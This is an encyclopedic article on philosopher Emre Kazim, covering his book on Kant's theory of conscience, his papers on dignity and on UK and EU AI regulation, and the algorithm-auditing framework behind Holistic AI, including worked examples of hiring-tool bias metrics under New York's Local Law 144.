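# Emre Kazim: from a doctorate on Kant to AI ethics research and Holistic AI

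## Training in chemistry and philosophy, and a book on Kant, up to 2017

Emre Kazim is a philosopher and entrepreneur who works on the auditing and governance of artificial intelligence (AI). In 2020 he co-founded Holistic AI, which sells software for this work, and he runs it as co-CEO with Adriano Koshiyama. Before that he worked in the computer science department of University College London (UCL) on AI ethics, the study of how people should design and use AI systems and what harms these systems can do. According to Holistic AI's biography of him, *Emre Kazim*, he has published more than 50 peer-reviewed articles.

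He uses three terms throughout his later work. An algorithm audit is a structured check of an AI system, and of how its makers built it, against legal, ethical and technical criteria. AI assurance covers the services, such as audits and certification, that give outsiders grounds to trust an AI system. AI governance means the rules, roles and checks by which an organisation or a state controls its use of AI.

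His first book belongs to a different field. It is a study of what the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) meant by conscience.

### Education

Kazim moved from chemistry to philosophy, as he described on a podcast that the law firm WSGR published in October 2025. Holistic AI lists an MSci in chemistry (a British degree combining undergraduate and master's study) and an MA and PhD in philosophy. It names UCL and King's College London as his universities, but does not say which degrees he took at each. Only the doctorate can be matched to a university with certainty, because Brill, which published Kazim's *Kant on Conscience* (2017), lists it as King's College London, 2016. According to *Emre Kazim*, published by the arts organisation International Curators Forum, he also studied at Toronto and Cambridge, though the Forum does not specify what he studied there or whether he took a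 degree. Holistic AI, Brill and the Forum do not name his doctoral supervisor.

When the book came out, Brill described Kazim as a researcher on early modern ethical thought, with interests in the history of secularism and in political normativity (roughly, what makes political rules binding). The description did not mention AI. Kazim was at UCL by 2021, when he returned to a Kantian theme in a paper on human dignity.

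### Many descriptions of one thing

Kant held that moral requirements, which he called the moral law, come from reason itself, not from custom or desire. He thought an action has moral worth only when someone does it because it is right. His two most widely read books on ethics, the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* and the *Critique of Practical Reason*, say almost nothing about conscience. In *Kant's Theory of Conscience*, Samuel Kahn (2021) found only three mentions in them, all in passing. Kant discussed conscience at greater length in works of the 1790s, chiefly an essay on theodicy (the attempt to justify God in the face of evil), *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* and the *Metaphysics of Morals*. Other sources are Kant's private notes and the notebooks that originated with his students.

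These texts describe conscience so differently that a reader could fairly conclude Kant used the word for several ideas. He lists conscience among the preconditions of morality "on the part of feeling". He also defines it as a power of judgement that judges itself, compares it to a criminal court, and connects it with being answerable to God. In some of the student notebooks it is an instinct.

Kazim denies this. His "Unity Thesis" is that the various descriptions (practical reason, a feeling, a power, a court, a judgement, the voice of God) are coherent aspects of a single thing, and he presents it as a break with the scholarly consensus. Brill also describes the book as the first systematic treatment of the subject, which has to refer to its scope, since philosophers including Allen Wood, Owen Ware and Marijana Vujosevic had already written on Kantian conscience.

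The court best shows how such a unity might work, because it includes reason, judgement, awareness and feeling. In Kahn's account of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, the understanding acts as legislator and supplies the moral rule. The power of judgement then decides whether an action that falls under the rule has taken place, and imputes it to the agent. Reason gives the verdict, guilty or not guilty. Kant defines conscience as the consciousness of this inner court. He says that the pain of a guilty verdict is a natural effect, like fear, but has a moral origin.

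The book, subtitled *A Unified Approach to Moral Self-Consciousness*, has four main chapters between an introduction and a conclusion. Kazim begins with the relation between the judgement and the feeling, and Umut Eldem describes his solution in *Kant's Conception of Conscience* (2020). Kazim takes Kant's definition of thinking, "cognition through concepts", and holds that conscience is a type of thinking with two aspects. The first is "intellectual conscience", which is the judgement of the internal court. The second is the effect of that judgement on moral feeling, which is the agent's consciousness of the verdict and motivates the agent. The feeling is therefore part of conscience, but it is secondary to the judgement and depends on it.

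Kant's published wording supports this ordering well. He writes that conscience affects moral feeling "through its act", and he calls conscience an intellectual predisposition. Kahn uses both passages against Wood's view that conscience is itself a feeling. But Kahn also cites contrary evidence, such as a handwritten note from the 1760s in which Kant defines conscience as moral feeling applied to one's own actions.

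In lecture notes of 1784, Kant still allowed that conscience can make mistakes, but in the 1790s he denied it. Knappik and Mayr (2019), in *An Erring Conscience is an Absurdity*, argue that his whole view of conscience shifted around 1790. If they are right, a Unity Thesis about the late works is much easier to defend than one about everything Kant wrote on the subject, because it would not have to account for early definitions that he gave up.

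The same chapter discusses a difficulty raised by Dean Moyar, another Kant scholar. Kant makes conscience a precondition of being a responsible agent, yet the inner court seems to require prior moral judgements, so conscience and moral judgement appear to presuppose each other. Anyone who agrees with Kazim that conscience is a judgement has to distinguish the judgement about what duty requires from the court's judgement on the agent.

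### Why an erring conscience is "an absurdity"

The third chapter, on errors and failures, deals with Kant's claim in the *Metaphysics of Morals* that "an erring conscience is an absurdity". Taken at face value, this looks plainly false, because people do terrible things with a clear conscience.

Suppose a nurse thinks hard about whether to tell a patient's family the diagnosis and wrongly decides that she ought to. Kant accepts that her belief about what duty requires is false, since it came from the understanding, which can err. Whether she really takes disclosure to be right is a separate question. In the theodicy essay, Kant says that I judge whether a statement is true by comparing it with its object, and whether I am truthful in making it by comparing it with myself, that is, with what I actually hold. I can be mistaken in the first comparison, but Kant thinks that I have "immediate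 consciousness" of the second. Eldem compares this to sight, where I can be wrong that there is an object in front of me, but hardly wrong that there seems to be one.

So the claim is much narrower than it sounds, since a conscience that cannot err in this sense is no guide to what is right. In an earlier paper, also called *Kant's Theory of Conscience*, Kahn concludes that the claim has no bearing on the problem of moral knowledge.

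Kant adds that nothing more can be required of someone who has acted in accordance with conscience "as far as guilt or innocence is concerned". He does not think this excuses every sincere fanatic, because conscience also checks whether the agent has taken proper care in working out what duty is, and nobody may act while there is a risk that the action is wrong. His example is an inquisitor who condemns a heretic to death. Kant says it is certain that taking a life is wrong, while the supposed exception for heretics rests on revelation and testimony, which are never certain. An inquisitor who had looked into the matter honestly would have noticed this uncertainty. Kant therefore concludes that the man acted without conscience, rather than following an erring conscience.

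This second function is harder to see as infallible. The nurse plausibly cannot be wrong about what she now thinks is right. But whether she has examined the question thoroughly enough depends on what she did over the past hour or week, and people often overrate their own thoroughness. Kant himself is pessimistic about self-knowledge. Eldem accepts that we cannot err about whether we have examined ourselves, but whether we have done so enough is a separate question, and we know the answer to it much less immediately. The demand for certainty also raises an old worry. Kahn remarks that some readers will think certainty goes with the worst abuses of morality more often than doubt does. Kahn answers that taking due care need not end in certainty, and that the demand for certainty is not obviously central to Kant's ethics.

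Kazim calls the claim the "Absurdity Thesis". He follows it with sections on subjective certainty and conscientiousness, then turns to moral failures and errors. This order makes sense because an agent can still go wrong even if conscience does not err. The agent's moral beliefs may be false, or the agent may hear the verdict of conscience and ignore it. Kant thinks that a thoroughly depraved person can stop heeding conscience but will always hear it.

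### Lying to oneself, and getting better

The fourth chapter is on internal lies. Kant thinks that people lie to themselves and can feign conviction even in their "inner professions", which is hard to explain if they are immediately aware of what they hold to be true. Kazim starts from lying as intentional untruth, then distinguishes lies that violate a duty to others from lies that violate a duty to oneself. He also treats lying separately under right and under virtue, the two halves of the *Metaphysics of Morals*. Right concerns outward conduct that a state can enforce, while virtue includes a person's inner disposition, which no external judge can see. Internal lies fall under virtue, so conscience can judge them.

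Kant's standard for lying is stricter than the everyday one. Kahn imagines a scholar at a conference who has to answer in a hurry whether he still believes the thesis of a paper he published a year earlier. He says yes without thinking. Even if he does believe it, and would have found this out by reflecting, on Kant's account he may still have told a wrongful lie, because he professed a belief he had not checked. This helps explain how self-deception and an unerring conscience can coexist, because the liar need not misread his own conviction if he declines to examine it and then speaks as if he had.

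In the fifth chapter Kazim treats the cultivation of conscience as an "indirect duty". This helps with another apparent contradiction, that Kant writes in some places of a duty of conscience and in others calls such a duty absurd. There cannot be a duty to acquire a conscience, since a being without one could not recognise any duties. But someone who has a conscience can listen to it more or less carefully, and Kant does require people to sharpen their attention to "the voice of the inner judge", because doing so helps them fulfil all their other duties.

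The chapter's last sections concern God. Kant thought that in a court where the accused is also the judge, the prosecutor would always lose. So people picture the judge as someone else, a "scrutinizer of hearts" who sees the motives they hide from themselves. Kazim discusses this as a "rational religious representation" of the inner court, which makes God part of how a person pictures the court and not a rival source of commands. He then asks why anyone needs such representations. The question is fair, because in lecture notes of 1793–94 Kant allows that an unbeliever with moral principles can have a conscience too. Ware takes the imagined judge to be the person one ought to be. Eldem thinks Kant needs something stronger, because my better self might know my motives no better than I do, whereas God would.

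### How later scholars took it

Eldem raises a serious objection to the book in a single paragraph. Kant says that conscience is involuntary and cannot err, but he treats thinking and judging as spontaneous acts, which the mind can perform badly. If conscience were a type of thinking, as Kazim holds, it would have to be involuntary and unerring thinking, and Eldem sees no place for that in Kant's account of the mind. Eldem makes the same objection to Vujosevic and to Knappik and Mayr, who treat conscience as a judgement about one's own moral judgements. Eldem proposes instead that conscience joins intellect and feeling, and that it is distinguished by awe, which Kant glosses as "respect coupled with fear". On this view, the content of a verdict may be mistaken, but the voice of conscience that delivers it is not, because it is a felt response that nobody produces at will.

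The objection is weaker than it first appears. Some judgements are safe from error because of what they are about. "I take this to be wrong" is one, and it is the kind of judgement Kant says a person can stand by. In the *Religion*, he also defines conscience as "the moral power of judgment directed toward itself". Anyone who separates conscience from judgement has to explain that definition away, but Eldem leaves the book for another paper. Kant's lectures also allow for involuntary judging. Kahn points out that in the notes of 1784, agents can judge their own actions at will, but conscience judges them whether they will it or not. Eldem would answer that these notes predate Kant's mature view. They do, but the change usually dated to around 1790 concerns error, not the will.

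Eldem's own solution also has a problem. To support the infallibility of feeling, Eldem cites a passage of the *Critique of Pure Reason* in which Kant says that the senses do not err because they do not judge at all. A conscience that was immune to error in that way could not be right about anything either, which fits poorly with the idea of conscience as a court. The two readings are also closer than the dispute suggests, since both include a verdict and a feeling that it causes. Kazim puts the judgement first and counts the feeling as its effect, while Eldem insists that conscience proper must include the feeling, since otherwise some further capacity would have to turn verdicts into remorse.

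Kahn's view is closer to Kazim's, though Kahn doesn't mention him in the pages on feeling. Kahn too holds that most of Kant's seemingly inconsistent remarks on conscience fit together when read in context, and that conscience causes feeling but is not itself a feeling. Kahn disagrees with Knappik and Mayr about what conscience judges. They read the late Kant as confining it to the second-order task of scrutinising one's own judging, while Kahn holds that it also finds the agent guilty or innocent of a wrong. Kant's court passage of 1797, which refers to deeds, condemnation and acquittal, favours Kahn's reading. It also favours the Unity Thesis, which requires the same conscience to do both tasks.

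## AI ethics and regulation papers at University College London, 2018 to 2023

Kazim met Adriano Koshiyama at UCL in 2018, according to the International Curators Forum, which gives Kazim's title there as Research Fellow in Computer Science. Holistic AI says his job was to develop an interdisciplinary response to AI ethics. Neither source gives dates for the post, but he kept it for a time after he and Koshiyama founded their company in 2020. A correction by Hanna and Kazim (2021) still listed his UCL address in August of that year.

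Kazim published often in these years, always with co-authors. The computer science bibliography dblp lists 17 of his journal articles from 2021 to 2023, excluding corrections. Seven of them comment on a document from a government, a regulator or the European Union (EU).

### Defining the field

Kazim and Koshiyama's introduction to the field, *A high-level overview of AI ethics*, was in circulation by 2020 and appeared in the journal *Patterns* in 2021. They treat AI ethics as a young part of digital ethics, which deals with concerns about new digital technologies in general. They define AI ethics in two ways. As applied ethics, it studies "the psychological, social and political impact of AI". As "human-centric" ethics, it is about developing and using AI systems that respect human dignity and autonomy.

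The applied definition lets someone study a hiring tool's impact without a view on whether people have dignity. The human-centric definition makes dignity part of the subject, so someone has to explain what dignity is.

Kazim and Koshiyama (2020), in *The interrelation between data and AI ethics*, briefly describe the history of AI ethics. They say the field began with lists of principles, then engineers tried to build ethics into their designs, and by 2020 the field had moved on to standards, audits and certification. Their paper belongs to this last phase.

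### Privacy and fairness in impact assessments

An impact assessment evaluates in writing how a system may affect people, usually before anyone uses it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires one when an organisation's handling of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. Kazim and Koshiyama ask whether AI needs an assessment of its own.

Regulators could place AI under data protection. On this view, existing rules already cover AI, because new technology can trigger a data protection assessment, and European guidance gives face recognition as an example. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, seemed to lean this way when it retitled its draft "AI auditing framework" as "Guidance on AI and data protection". Regulators could also adapt the existing assessment to AI, which would save them from writing a new framework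 and let them use years of practical experience. Or they could make AI assessments independent of data protection, because an organisation can secure and balance its data, comply with every data rule, and still run a system that treats people unfairly or that nobody can explain.

Kazim and Koshiyama's main argument against a simple merger is that privacy and fairness involve different kinds of trade-offs. They read data protection mainly as an expression of privacy, and AI ethics mainly as an expression of fairness. In their view, full privacy would be ideal, and people give some of it up for other things, such as accuracy. Fairness has no such ideal because people disagree about what it is. For example, equality of opportunity competes with equality of outcome, and a measure that brings parity between men and women may worsen the balance between racial groups.

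The two values also conflict in practice. An auditor checking whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic group usually needs data on applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law restricts especially tightly. Kazim and Koshiyama add that full anonymisation, which once seemed to solve both problems, can hide bias in the data.

This is a good argument for treating the assessments as different tasks, but it separates the values too sharply. The GDPR requires organisations to process data fairly and limits decisions made solely by automated means, so it already contains some of what the paper assigns to AI ethics. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, falls between the paper's options. It requires some organisations that use high-risk AI to assess the effects on fundamental rights, and treats this as a complement to the data protection assessment where there is one.

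They also point out that lawmakers call dignity, non-discrimination and data protection fundamental, which suggests that these cannot be traded off, while engineers and regulators are told to balance values according to context. For privacy, the authors reply that legal status does not settle the philosophical question, since philosophers disagree about whether privacy is basic or derives from something else, such as dignity.

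### Dignity as the foundation

Kazim wrote about human dignity with Robert Hanna, a philosopher in Boulder, Colorado, who has written several books in the Kantian tradition. In *Philosophical foundations for digital ethics and AI Ethics*, Hanna and Kazim (2021) complain that AI ethics has become a "big tent" without shared basic concepts. They want to base it on dignity in Kant's sense, a worth that has no price and makes it wrong to treat a person as a mere means. Kazim's book on conscience interpreted Kant, whereas this paper uses only the parts of Kant that he and Hanna find defensible. Much of its metaphysics comes from Hanna's earlier work, some of it written with the philosopher Michelle Maiese.

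To show that dignity exists, Hanna and Kazim ask someone who denies it: could you rationally consent to being beheaded merely because of your skin colour, gender or religion, and if not, why not? They expect the sceptic to say no, and hold that any adequate reason amounts to saying that nobody may treat the sceptic as a mere thing. Since this prohibition is part of what dignity is, they conclude that the sceptic has admitted to having dignity.

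But the sceptic has other reasons to refuse. "I want to go on living" is a good one. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their effects on well-being, could add that the killing would cause pain and grief and do no good. Both reasons can be stated without mentioning a worth beyond price. Hanna and Kazim assert that all such reasons are equivalent to an appeal to dignity, which is what the sceptic disputes.

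They could reply that these reasons explain why the sceptic would refuse, but not why the killing would be wrong even if others gained more from it than the victim lost. Many people think it would be. But the question was about consent, and a sceptic can refuse consent without claiming that the killing is absolutely forbidden. If the sceptic did claim this, it would only show that the sceptic is inconsistent, since people can presuppose things that are false.

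The paper also contradicts itself on whether anyone could rationally consent to being treated as a mere means. In the introduction it states that no one could, but later it states that someone could, and cites a German cannibalism case from 2002. The paper needs the later claim to argue that consent and not being treated as a mere means are separate requirements.

Hanna and Kazim also argue that the worth of a person is infinite, but their mathematics is wrong. Georg Cantor proved that no list can contain all the real numbers. Changing the first digit of the first number on a list, the second digit of the second, and so on produces a number that is missing from the list. Hanna and Kazim apply this method to an imagined list of all economic and instrumental values and conclude that it yields a value "categorically higher" than everything listed. But Cantor's missing number is an ordinary real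 number, and it may be smaller than many numbers on the list. They also say that, as in the arithmetic of infinite cardinal numbers, N people have N times the value of one. But in that arithmetic, N × κ = κ for any infinite κ and any positive whole number N, so saving two people would be no better than saving one. Their ethics doesn't need this argument, because one can hold that nobody may trade a person for money without first deciding how large a person's worth is.

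Hanna and Kazim's account of what dignity requires is more useful. Under it, treatment respects people only if it does not make them mere means or mere things, if they can rationally consent to it, and if it is kind, in the sense of attending to true human needs such as food, health, safety and education. Aid that keeps a poor person just short of starvation may meet the first two conditions, but it fails the third because it leaves that person in constant need, which Hanna and Kazim call oppression.

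### Must a person be alive?

In the paper's account, dignity belongs to "real persons". These are conscious animals that, among other capacities, can want to act on some of their desires and not others, an idea taken from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Some human beings do not qualify, such as an infant born without most of its brain. Members of other species might, but machines and companies cannot.

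The "essential embodiment thesis" holds that minds like ours extend through the whole living body, not just the brain, and that they can exist only in a living organism. Only the second claim matters for AI, because it rules out such minds in machines.

Hanna and Kazim defend their theory of mind and body by listing its advantages over rivals and giving seven short arguments against the view that people are machines. Even if they worked, most of these arguments would show only that people are not computers, and would leave open whether a computer could be conscious. For example, one relies on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true sentences it cannot prove. Hanna and Kazim infer that no machine could have our mathematical knowledge. A standard objection is that people can know such a sentence is true only if they know the system is consistent,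 and often they don't.

John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment comes closer. In it, a person follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and gives good answers without understanding any Chinese. At most this shows that running a program is not enough for understanding, not that understanding requires life. Another of the seven arguments is circular, since it rests on the claim that machines cannot act for the highest good "precisely because they inherently lack consciousness".

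They also appeal to David Chalmers's "zombies", imaginary physical duplicates of conscious beings that have no experience. If zombies are possible, no physical arrangement guarantees consciousness, not even a living body. This is hard to reconcile with their own view that mind and living body necessarily go together. They cite the first eight chapters of Chalmers's book, while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* cites the ninth as an example of the opposing view, that intelligence needs no particular material and could arise in silicon.

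A better reason for the premise is that every being we know to be conscious is alive. That is a fair reason to doubt that a given machine is conscious, but it doesn't establish Hanna and Kazim's much stronger claim that a conscious being must be alive.

### Computers as tools

Hanna and Kazim define AI as machinery that processes information by the rules of computation towards an end that people set in advance. They conclude that computers are tools, "nothing more and nothing less", and that people alone are responsible for what becomes of digital technology. Hanna has kept this view, and in *Why Read Digital Technology for Humans* makes it the core thesis of a book published in 2025.

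The part about responsibility can stand without the embodiment thesis, but "nothing more" depends on it. A sheepdog matters morally even though a farmer decides what it is for. Concluding that computers don't matter morally requires a reason to think they lack a mind, so the weakness of the embodiment premise weakens that conclusion too. "Set in advance" is also too simple for systems that learn from data, because their designers choose a training objective but do not specify everything the system will learn to do.

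The practical conclusions depend less on the metaphysics. Hanna and Kazim condemn digital manipulation, discrimination, and mass data collection without rational consent. Some employers monitored staff working from home during the pandemic. Hanna and Kazim hold that this violates workers' dignity, even where it is legal, unless the workers consent, and that employers may not make consent a condition of the job. For people who cannot give a considered answer, they use John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" and ask what someone would agree to without knowing who they were. This test is less decisive than they suggest, because someone who might turn out to be the employer could well accept some monitoring.

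### Is dignity too vague to use?

In *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025) raise objections that apply to any theory of this kind, though they do not discuss Hanna and Kazim. They find six uses of "dignity" in the EU's AI Act but no definition. The word can refer to rank, good manners, merit, or a worth that all humans share. Writers have used it to argue both for and against care robots for the elderly. It often stands in for something more specific, such as autonomy or equality, which would be clearer to name directly. Rueda and colleagues also find it puzzling that AI could threaten a worth that nobody can lose.

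Hanna and Kazim can answer much of this from their own text. In 2021 they also complained that official documents appeal to dignity without explaining it, and they supplied a definition and three conditions. They can also resolve the puzzle about loss, since in their view people always keep their dignity, even if they behave badly, and violating it means treating them without the respect it calls for. Rueda and colleagues accept that critics probably mean something like this.

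The charge that dignity stands in for other concepts is harder to answer. The verdict on the monitored workers rests almost entirely on consent, and a reader could reach it without the concept of dignity. Hanna and Kazim would say that dignity explains why consent matters. Perhaps it does, but they have made the concept precise by tying it to a disputed theory of mind that engineers and legislators have little reason to accept.

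Others have defended the word "dignity" on more practical grounds. Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues (2025), in *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics*, reply to Rueda and colleagues that making it precise is neither difficult nor onerous and could lead to better designs. Santa Clara University's *Is Dignity a Bad Idea for AI Ethics* cites the word's place in the UN Charter and the political order built on it, which is a reason to keep the word but does not define it.

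Rueda and colleagues also describe a debate about whether machines could have dignity. The philosophers J. S. Gordon and Kęstutis Mosakas argue that machines with the right properties could, whatever they were made of. Both start from a broadly Kantian idea of dignity, so Kant's ethics alone does not exclude machines. Hanna and Kazim exclude them on the basis of the embodiment thesis.

Another doubt is whether dignity, an idea with Western and Christian roots, can serve a global AI ethics. Kazim worked on a non-Western alternative, Ubuntu, with Arthur Gwagwa, a researcher on AI ethics in Africa. Ubuntu is an African ethical tradition often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other people. It begins with relationships, whereas Hanna and Kazim ground dignity in capacities that each individual has. Kazim and Gwagwa's 2022 article with Airlie Hilliard is about the place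 of Ubuntu in debates on global inclusion in AI. Gwagwa also led a 2021 research road map on responsible AI in African countries, with Kazim as one of his six co-authors and agriculture as the case study.

### Commentaries on British and European regulation

Hanna and Kazim wanted the law on digital technology to follow morality as closely as possible, whatever the consequences for companies and governments. In his commentaries on regulation, Kazim discussed the laws and policies that governments were writing at the time.

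The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 aimed to make AI central to Britain's development as a "global science and innovation superpower". Kazim reviewed it with six others, including Charles Kerrigan, a partner at the law firm CMS, and Elizabeth Lomas and Denise Almeida of UCL. Their paper, *Innovation and opportunity* (Kazim, Almeida et al., 2021), called the strategy a "step-change" and described it primarily as a "signalling" document that set out a vision of innovation supported by a framework for trust. In a shorter version for The Global Legal Post, they noted that AI now had its own strategy, whereas earlier it had come under others.

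The UK government seemed to be moving towards lighter data protection than the EU's, with less paperwork, and Kazim and colleagues asked whether this was a step back for people's rights. British firms that handle Europeans' data would have to follow the EU's rules anyway. Kazim and colleagues also questioned whether regulating AI sector by sector was feasible, raised the issue of legal liability, and found no method for involving the people affected. In *A display of innovation and opportunity in the UK's National AI Strategy*, Kazim and Kerrigan added that Britain should state more clearly which lines it would not cross.

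The Labour government that took office in 2024 kept the emphasis on growth in its predecessor's strategy. When it published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* in January 2025, it described AI as potentially its "single biggest lever" for achieving its goals, above all economic growth. Data protection rules were loosened more slowly than the reviewers had reason to expect. One reform bill lapsed with the 2024 election, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made more modest changes.

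Markus Trengove, who co-wrote four journal articles with Kazim in these years, led a critical review of the UK's Online Safety Bill in 2022. Kazim, Almeida and Lomas were among the co-authors. The bill required online platforms to protect users from illegal and harmful material. Late in 2022 the government dropped the bill's most disputed part, which covered material that is legal but harmful to adults. Parliament passed the rest in September 2023, and it became law as the Online Safety Act the following month.

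Kazim also wrote a commentary on the EU's proposed AI Act with Trengove, Kerrigan, Almeida and Lomas. It appeared online before its 2023 journal issue and covered a "compromise text", a redraft by the country then chairing the EU's Council of member governments. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 as Regulation 2024/1689. It entered into force that August, and its obligations take effect in stages.

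## Algorithm auditing and the company Holistic AI, from 2020

In *The Rise of Algorithmic Auditing*, an interview with Elliot Leavy, Kazim explained how he came to auditing and to founding Holistic AI with Koshiyama in 2020. After his doctorate, he wrote an article arguing that AI and blockchain called for a new look at the social contract. The article led him to work with others on what they then called digital ethics. The idea of auditing came at least two years later, from a project for a national AI certification service that involved government, industry and universities. He said audits were meant to create a public standard that people could trust.

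The fullest statement of the idea is *Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024). Its 22 authors include Philip Treleaven, a UCL computer scientist, and Airlie Hilliard, who also worked with Kazim on hiring tools. The group predicts that algorithm audits will become a legal requirement, as financial audits are, and that a new industry will supply them. It divides the work into four parts. In development, the makers build and document the system. In assessment, the auditor tests how it behaves. Mitigation means fixing the problems found in testing, and assurance means declaring that the system meets a standard set beforehand.

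The paper first circulated in 2021 as a preprint, *Towards Algorithm Auditing*, with 20 authors; Hilliard and Siddhant Chatterjee joined later. Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven also published a shorter version, *Algorithm Auditing*, in 2022. The preprint's abstract opened with Volkswagen's diesel scandal and Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost about $450 million through a software fault. By 2024 the authors had replaced these with a Google photo classifier that labelled a Black couple as gorillas and a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages. The new cases suit the argument better, since Volkswagen's software cheated emissions tests as its makers intended. The larger change was in the law. In the published version the authors could cite two laws that require audits, New York City's Local Law 144 and the EU's Digital Services Act, neither of which was in force when the preprint appeared.

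### What an auditor looks for

Koshiyama and colleagues sort the risks into four kinds: robustness (whether a system is accurate and can withstand tampering), fairness (whether it treats people or groups unjustly), explainability (whether users and developers can understand its decisions), and privacy (whether it leaks personal or confidential data). In a July 2024 summary for the OECD, also called *Towards algorithm auditing*, they added efficacy, the risk that a system does its intended job badly, especially on data it has not seen. The 2024 paper had put accuracy under robustness. Separating efficacy from robustness makes sense because a system can be very hard to attack and still do its job badly.

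Each risk needs different checks at different stages of the work. For fairness, the auditor looks at whether the training data represents the population, whether the developers constrained the model to treat groups alike, and how its results differ between groups. Someone has to keep measuring fairness after launch.

Fixing one problem can make another worse. In one example, the authors plot many versions of a model by accuracy and by the gap between two groups' rates of favourable results. They accept a gap of up to 0.1 in either direction and an accuracy of at least 0.53, and only three versions qualify. Measurements cannot determine these limits. The authors leave the choice to the business and its users, guided by regulations and common practice, so auditors should report who chose the limits and why.

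Another example is a model that processes mortgage applications. Its developers had not given it the applicants' sex, yet income mattered considerably more to its decisions about women than about men. Developers therefore still need to test a model for bias after removing a sensitive variable.

### Seven levels of access

Engineers usually call an audit "white-box" if the auditor can see everything and "black-box" if the auditor can only query the system. Koshiyama and colleagues replace these two categories with seven levels of access.

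| Level | What the auditor can use | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Process | Checklists and documents, but not the model | Checks on how the developers work |
| 2. Model | The model's answers to artificial inputs | Attacks meant to cause errors; tests of which variables matter |
| 3. Input | The real input data and the model's predictions | Comparison of groups' selection rates |
| 4. Outcome | The correct outcomes as well | Accuracy and error rates for each group |
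| 5. Parameters | The ability to change the model's settings | Tests of how stable the results are |
| 6. Learning goal | The objective used in training | Retraining and stress tests |
| 7. White box | Everything, including the type of model | Full review of design, testing and security |

More access gives a more detailed report but leaves the company fewer secrets. The authors suggest that regulators use the scale to balance detail against secrecy, with more access where the stakes are higher. The scale is more useful than the old pair of terms because it lets a regulator say exactly what a company must hand over.

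The authors think white-box access, the top of the scale, suits internal auditors or in-house consultants, since outsiders would need agreements on confidentiality and intellectual property. The difficulty is that this gives the closest view of a system to the people who depend most on its owner. Financial auditors routinely see confidential accounts, so the problem looks solvable, but only if a law or contract gives outsiders the access.

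The authors rank process access at the bottom of the scale, as if an auditor with more data would learn everything a process audit could show. *The argument for holistic AI audits*, an article on the OECD's site with a diagram from Holistic AI, contains a counterexample. If a hiring tool gives one group lower scores and the employer adjusts the scores by group until the results look balanced, an auditor who compares only the results will find nothing wrong. But the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids this adjustment, and an auditor who asked how the employer produced the scores might well find out about it. The article recommends combining both kinds of audit.

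Koshiyama and colleagues also say that the Digital Services Act, which makes very large online platforms undergo a yearly independent audit, requires only process access. This understates the Act, because Article 37 obliges platforms to give auditors access to all relevant data and premises.

### From audit to assurance

When an audit finds a fault, the developers correct the system and an auditor tests it again. The results are then combined with an impact assessment and a governance review, which covers matters such as who is responsible if the system fails. The authors propose monitoring the system with a traffic-light display and using "red teaming", in which testers act as attackers, to look for risks that nobody has listed. The resulting documents can support a certificate and perhaps, later, an insurance policy.

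Assurance in this sense covers only the standard or law that the auditor tested against, as the authors acknowledge, so a tool that passes a bias audit may still break data protection law.

They leave open who should issue certificates and whether the certifier should be separate from the auditor. This matters because they also assume that the auditor will recommend the fixes, so an auditor who retests the corrected system is partly evaluating their own advice.

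### Hiring tools and New York's Local Law 144

Hiring was an early test of the framework. *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* (2021), which Kazim and Koshiyama wrote with Hilliard and Roseline Polle, covers software that screens CVs, scores video interviews or estimates personality from games. Amazon had abandoned a hiring tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Kazim and colleagues call this indirect discrimination, in which a system infers a protected trait from other information, such as education or housing. They propose that auditors examine the data, the model and how developers built it. They also want closer scrutiny of tools that decide who gets a final interview than of those that remove clearly unqualified applicants at the start.

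Leavy asked Kazim how an algorithm could be fair when the humans who make it are biased. Kazim replied that if human performance is the benchmark, one might as well use an algorithm and make it as good as possible. This is reasonable for a tested tool, but it doesn't account for scale, since many employers may buy the same biased tool and it could then affect more applicants than a biased manager at one firm.

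New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions on hiring and promotion. Employers must publish a summary of the results. The audit must compare groups by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. Its main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

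If a tool selected 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women, the selection rates would be 0.40 and 0.30, and the impact ratio for women would be 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. US federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though Local Law 144 sets no pass mark.

The figure is not very firm, because the numbers are small. With two more women selected, the ratio would be 0.81. Kazim and colleagues list another test, which counts a result as unfair if it is more than two standard deviations from the expected result. If sex made no difference, about 28 of the 64 people selected would be women. The actual 24 is about 1.4 standard deviations short, so the tool fails one common test and passes another. With ten times as many applicants in the same proportions, the ratio would be the same, but the shortfall would be about 4.4 standard deviations.

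The ratio also doesn't account for who was suitable for the job. Suppose a careful manual review finds that 50 of the men and 30 of the women were well qualified, and that everyone the tool selected was among them. The tool then chose 80% of the qualified men (40 of 50) and 80% of the qualified women (24 of 30). The measure called equal opportunity difference compares these two percentages, and by that measure the tool is perfectly fair. The gap would come from the pool of applicants or from a biased idea of "qualified", and an auditor could not tell which from the ratio. A ratio of 1 would not prove the tool fair either, since it could select men and women equally often while choosing unqualified women over qualified ones.

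Kazim and colleagues also list the average odds difference, which takes in wrongly accepted candidates as well. For groups A and B it is

½ [(FPR_A − FPR_B) + (TPR_A − TPR_B)],

where FPR is the share of unsuitable candidates the tool accepts and TPR the share of suitable ones. The two gaps can cancel out. If the tool accepts 10 percentage points more of the unsuitable men than of the unsuitable women, but 10 points fewer of the suitable men than of the suitable women, the result is zero even though it serves both groups differently. It is safer to report the gaps separately.

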